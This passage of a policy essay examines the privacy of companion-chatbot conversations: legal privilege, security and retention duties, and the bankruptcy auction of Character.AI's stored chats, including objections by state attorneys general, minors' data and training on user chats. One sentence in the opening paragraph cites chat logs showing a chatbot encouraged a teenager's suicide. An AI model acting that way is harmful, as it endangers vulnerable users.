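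*Jaffee*'s reasoning also fits chatbots poorly, because people already confide in them on a huge scale without a privilege. Some may hold back once police use of chat logs becomes well known, but there is little evidence of this yet. A privilege could also keep important evidence out of court, such as chat logs showing that someone planned a murder or that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide. If the privilege belonged to the company, the company could use it to hide its own product's behaviour. A privilege would have to belong to the user, pass to the family after the user's death, and never protect the provider from a user's own claim.

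A limited legal privilege seems justified for a chatbot that a licensed clinician supervises as part of treatment, since the clinician already owes the patient confidentiality. For other companion chatbots, a strict warrant requirement for police and limits on demands for data in civil lawsuits would protect most users while still letting courts obtain evidence of serious harm. Even a broad privilege would not protect users' data from hackers, curious employees or advertisers.

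### Security duties and the value of keeping less

Providers should encrypt messages both in storage and as they move between servers. Encryption alone would not be enough, because a provider that holds the keys can decrypt a conversation for an employee or a court. Providers should also store account details separately from chats, so that someone who steals a conversation does not also get the user's email address. Staff should need a specific reason and a colleague's approval to open a conversation, and the system should log each access.

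Breach-notice laws protect users less than they might expect. Under the GDPR, a provider must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours and tell users promptly if the risk to them is high. Every American state has a breach-notice law, but most cover only specific data such as Social Security numbers, bank details or, in some states, medical information. A leak of someone's conversations about loneliness might not trigger them. The law should treat chats with a companion chatbot as sensitive whatever their subject and require the provider to tell users which conversations leaked.

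Providers should also publish regular reports on government requests, as OpenAI already does. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 requests and disclosed information from 132 accounts. A useful report would separate chats from account details, count refusals and voluntary disclosures, and show how often the provider warned the user first. Unless a court forbids it, as sometimes happens, providers should warn users early enough for them to object.

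Short retention limits the damage when these protections fail. Someone who sends a companion 40 messages a day creates 43,800 in three years. If the provider deletes messages after 30 days, a thief or investigator with access finds only 1,200. Fortune (2025) reported that intruders got 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that users had submitted for verification to Tea, a dating-safety app. The leak affected only people who had joined before February 2024, so the company had apparently kept these images for well over a year after it needed them.

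Data is safer still if the provider never stores it, because the provider cannot later leak it or give it to the police, whatever its policies say. The order to preserve ChatGPT's deleted chats did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had no record of their conversations to preserve.

Not storing data gives users only limited protection. The server behind Chattee Chat exposed messages as they passed through, so deleting them the next day would not have protected users from anyone who was watching. A court may also order a company to start keeping records. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California made a file-sharing site preserve data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory.

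A companion also has to store some history to remember its user. If only the user holds the key to that history, as in the sealed-hardware design described earlier, someone who stole the file or obtained it with a warrant could not read it without getting the key from the user.

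## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of stored conversations

A provider that runs out of money can sell its users' conversations, along with its other property, to pay its debts. This is now happening to Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

### From the filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. According to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell substantially all its assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. A buyer in such a sale usually gets the business without most of its old liabilities. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, leaving the app, the brand and the user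 accounts for another buyer.

Character.AI has 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Its stored records cover many more people. The proposed sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). Each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address, and users the company flagged also have risk scores. These scores resemble the safety labels described earlier, so a false alarm about self-harm could pass to the buyer along with the conversation that caused it.

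On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's template contract for bidders, filed on 5 November, contained none of these conditions.

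The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, objected on 27 October. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court. It also wanted a record of earlier versions and of how the company had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the ombudsman's task.

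By then the company had an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its bid set the minimum price for the auction, and in return it would receive $350,000 if someone else won. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) found that Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

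Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the deal falls through. Shannon must still approve both this sale and Disney's. The hearing has moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI hopes to complete both sales by the end of the month.

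### When a US court may approve a sale of personal data

In 2005, Congress wrote the main rule on selling personal information in bankruptcy, section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. Five years earlier, the failed online toy shop Toysmart had tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The rule applies to a company whose privacy policy forbids sharing personal information with outsiders. Such a company can sell the information if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise, it needs a court's approval after an ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held. The court must consider the terms of the sale and find that nobody has shown it would violate any other law.

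The ombudsman only advises the court. Under section 332, her report can cover the privacy policy, what consumers stand to gain or lose, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. She must report before any assets are sold, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The law allows the Trustee to appoint an ombudsman as late as seven days before the hearing. Thomson had 19 days, which is very little time to examine several years of privacy policies and the records of 21 million accounts.

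A company can largely avoid this rule by reserving the right to transfer data if it sells the business. Character.AI says its policy allows a transfer, but it also told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A user who read both could reasonably have expected that a new owner might take over the service without expecting the chats themselves to be for sale. Whether that user was misled depends partly on what the new owner does with the chats.

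The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personal information also fits chat logs poorly. It was designed around customer lists and covers details such as postal addresses, email addresses and card numbers. Other information counts only if disclosing it would allow someone to identify or contact the person. The sentence "I stopped my antidepressants after the divorce" might not qualify by itself, although many users would mind its sale far more than the sale of their email address. A court could treat the chat and the account details as one record, but the definition does not clearly require this.

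Under the Code, the policy that counts is the one in force on the day a company files for bankruptcy. On its own, this rule would let a company weaken its policy the week before filing, but consumer protection law makes that harder. The Federal Trade Commission has long maintained that a company needs users' clear consent before it uses their data in ways that materially contradict the promises it made when it collected the data.

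The wording of the privacy policy when each conversation was collected therefore matters. Suppose the user in the earlier example wrote about her antidepressants in 2023, and the company added a broader transfer clause in 2025. Her 2023 message could be covered by a stronger privacy promise than one she sent last month. The Trustee's request for earlier versions of the policy would help the court find such differences.

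California's privacy law helps the company by not treating a transfer as a "sale" when a buyer takes control of a business through bankruptcy and continues to follow the law. But the buyer must give users prominent notice before using the data in a way that is materially inconsistent with the promises made at collection. The same section does not authorise retroactive changes that would be unfair or deceptive.

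### What the November contract allowed

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November went further on users' data than the template. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes several new assurances by the seller, about privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. These assurances end when the sale closes, so nobody can hold the seller to them under the contract if they later prove false. The contract also required the court's order to include three terms that favour the buyer:

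| Term | What it would mean for users |
|---|---|
| The transfer needs no "further consent of any third parties" | Their chats move without anyone asking them again |
| The buyer has no liability for earlier "user interactions" | Someone harmed by a past conversation cannot claim against the new owner |
| The order imposes no duties that the buyer has not accepted | New privacy conditions could give the buyer a way out of the deal |

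The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments of its own for the period after closing, which is a more serious problem than the expiry of the seller's assurances. General laws would still apply to the buyer, but in many states they do little to protect an adult's chat logs. Sellers' assurances often expire at closing in bankruptcy sales, because the seller is about to distribute its money and shut down. Users probably could not have enforced these assurances anyway, since they were made to the buyer.

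The last term in the table puts pressure on the judge because, if he adds strict conditions, Smirks and Pangs might withdraw and Character.AI might close. That threat was stronger in November, when the only known bid was $10 million. There is now a backup bidder, and Smirks and Pangs has shown that it will pay much more than it first offered, so the judge can probably ask for better terms.

### The states' case and the company's answer

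In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that Character.AI was breaking its promise not to sell personal information, and that bankruptcy does not suspend privacy law. Federal law, for example, bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. The states added that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could pass the data to a related company or a later owner without telling anyone. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale, and to attach conditions to the rest.

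According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats. There is no public evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to sell them the chats. The objection is that nothing in the November contract would stop it from doing so.

Character.AI denies that the deal is a data sale. It says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that user information has to move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says that accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer, and that the buyer is committed to the existing safety and privacy standards.

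The company has a good point about continuity. Some users would grieve for a lost companion, and a history with every sensitive message removed would be little use to them. The states' request to exclude all sensitive data could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect, unless those users could keep their own chats.

But this argument applies only to people who still want the service. Even if all 12 million monthly users were American and had one account each, about 9 million of the 21 million US accounts would be idle in a given month. Since the 12 million are spread around the world, the real number of idle US accounts is presumably much higher. Someone who tried a therapist character for a week in 2023 gains nothing when a new owner receives the conversation.

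A new owner can also give users continued access to their old chats without using those chats for advertising or selling them to anyone else. If Smirks and Pangs only wants to run the platform, it would lose little by accepting those limits. So far, Character.AI has described the buyer's commitment to privacy in a press announcement, which is much harder to enforce than a court order.

### Minors' chats and the models trained on them

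The company's promise to leave out under-18 accounts improves on the sale the states described, but its wording may leave a gap. According to their filing, the states want to exclude chats that users "created when they were minors", while the company refers to "accounts of under-18 users". A person who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 is now about 19, so their account might be transferred with everything they wrote as a child.

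Excluding data by users' current age could miss many people who wrote messages as minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. Most of the minors' conversations must therefore be at least a year old, and more of the people who wrote them turn 18 every month. The exclusion would also miss children who gave a false date of birth, unless the company had since identified them. The court could solve the first problem by basing the exclusion on the user's age when they wrote each message, which the company can calculate from dates it already holds.

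Data that isn't transferred in the sale stays with the bankrupt company, which may have to preserve some of it for lawsuits and state investigations. The sale order should specify who will guard these records, who will pay to store them, and when they will be deleted.

The models are harder to separate. Smirks and Pangs is buying them, and Jones points out that Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company repurposed user data to fine-tune its model and concealed facts about its use of children's data, according to the law-firm article *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. If that is true, the buyer would benefit from minors' chats without receiving any of their accounts.

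The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. They cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with personal information that its Kurbo app had collected from young children. Everalbum, a photo app developer, had to delete models built from its users' biometric data. Both orders bound the company that had collected the data. Here, a bankruptcy court would impose the remedy, which would also affect a buyer.

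The best reason for deleting the models is that a company shouldn't be paid for something it built with data it had no right to use. But deleting them could shut down the service for millions of adults and leave much less money for creditors, who may include people the company harmed.

There may be a less drastic solution. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. An independent expert could check these records before the sale closes. If the company used minors' chats only for fine-tuning, the buyer could return to the underlying model and fine-tune it again without those chats. The court could let the existing models run in the meantime, with a firm deadline for replacing them.

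### How the 23andMe sale differed

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. In June 2025, a court in Missouri approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. The court did not require fresh consent, but TTAM had accepted several binding conditions:

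| | 23andMe, 2025 | Character.AI, contract of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing privacy policy | Buyer agreed to follow it | No commitment |
| Deletion requests | Buyer agreed to honour them | No commitment |
| Notice before closing | Email to customers | No commitment |
| Later sale of the data | Only to an owner that accepts the same privacy terms | No limit |

TTAM outbid the drug company Regeneron, which had offered $256 million and also promised to follow the privacy policy. Strong conditions therefore do not have to ruin a sale. The comparison is limited, however, because Wojcicki had an obvious personal interest in buying back the company, and 23andMe's data was worth far more to researchers than most chat logs would be.

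About 1.9 million customers asked 23andMe to delete their data in the months after it filed for bankruptcy. Many people will evidently act if they hear about a sale and have a working way to refuse. But 23andMe's customers knew they had given it a saliva sample, while someone who talked to a chatbot three years ago may not remember what they said, or even which app they used.

The 23andMe conditions also depended on public attention and on which bidder won. Character.AI's users could still get similar protection from Judge Shannon, but they had no right to it when they wrote their messages.

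### Duties to fix before a company fails

Character.AI's timetable allows 80 days between the bankruptcy filing and the planned closing of the sale. In that time, the company is losing money, bidders want certainty, and the court has to settle matters ranging from office leases to old lawsuits. This is a bad time to start deciding what users are owed. If the law set the terms beforehand, every bidder could account for them in its price.

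Providers should have to tell users about a proposed sale by email and in the app at least 30 days before transferring any data. The notice should name the buyer and the people who control it, since users would have learned almost nothing from the name "Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC" alone. It should also list the records that would transfer and include buttons to download or delete them.

The seller should need each user's agreement before transferring their chats. People who still use the app could answer the next time they open it, and those who refuse could start again with an empty account. If someone does not answer after several reminders, the seller should delete their chats. Some people will miss the reminders and lose chats they wanted to keep, so the waiting period should be fairly long, perhaps 90 days. If the sale closes sooner, the old company or an independent custodian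 could lock the accounts of users who have not answered until the period ends.

Germany's data protection authorities have taken a similar approach. Under guidance they agreed in 2019, a company selling its business can pass on some ordinary customer data if customers have had enough time to object, for example six weeks. The company needs customers' consent to pass on special category data, which companion chat logs nearly always contain.

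The buyer should have to keep the promises that applied when users wrote their messages, and should need separate consent for any new use. These duties should also bind any later buyer, and both users and regulators should be able to enforce them. Risk scores need a separate rule because, although the buyer has to protect users in danger, it can run its own checks on current conversations and has little need for old scores that may have been wrong.

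These rules would probably lower the price. The winning bid of $32 million comes to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million US accounts, and that also pays for the app, the brand and the models. Creditors can fairly complain about losing part of that money. But a bankrupt company can only sell what it owns, and if users gave it permission to keep their chats for one purpose, it never had an unlimited right to them.

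A provider may also close without finding a buyer. American bankruptcy law already has a procedure for this in health care. When a failed hospital or clinic cannot afford to store its patients' records, the bankruptcy trustee must publish a notice, try to contact the patients, and give them a year to claim their records before destroying any that remain unclaimed. Companion providers have no such duty because they are not health care businesses. The law could give their users a shorter version, with a few months to download their chats followed by verified deletion. It should also rank the cost of this work ahead of most other debts, because a company that is closing and out of money has little reason to spend anything on deleting old conversations.
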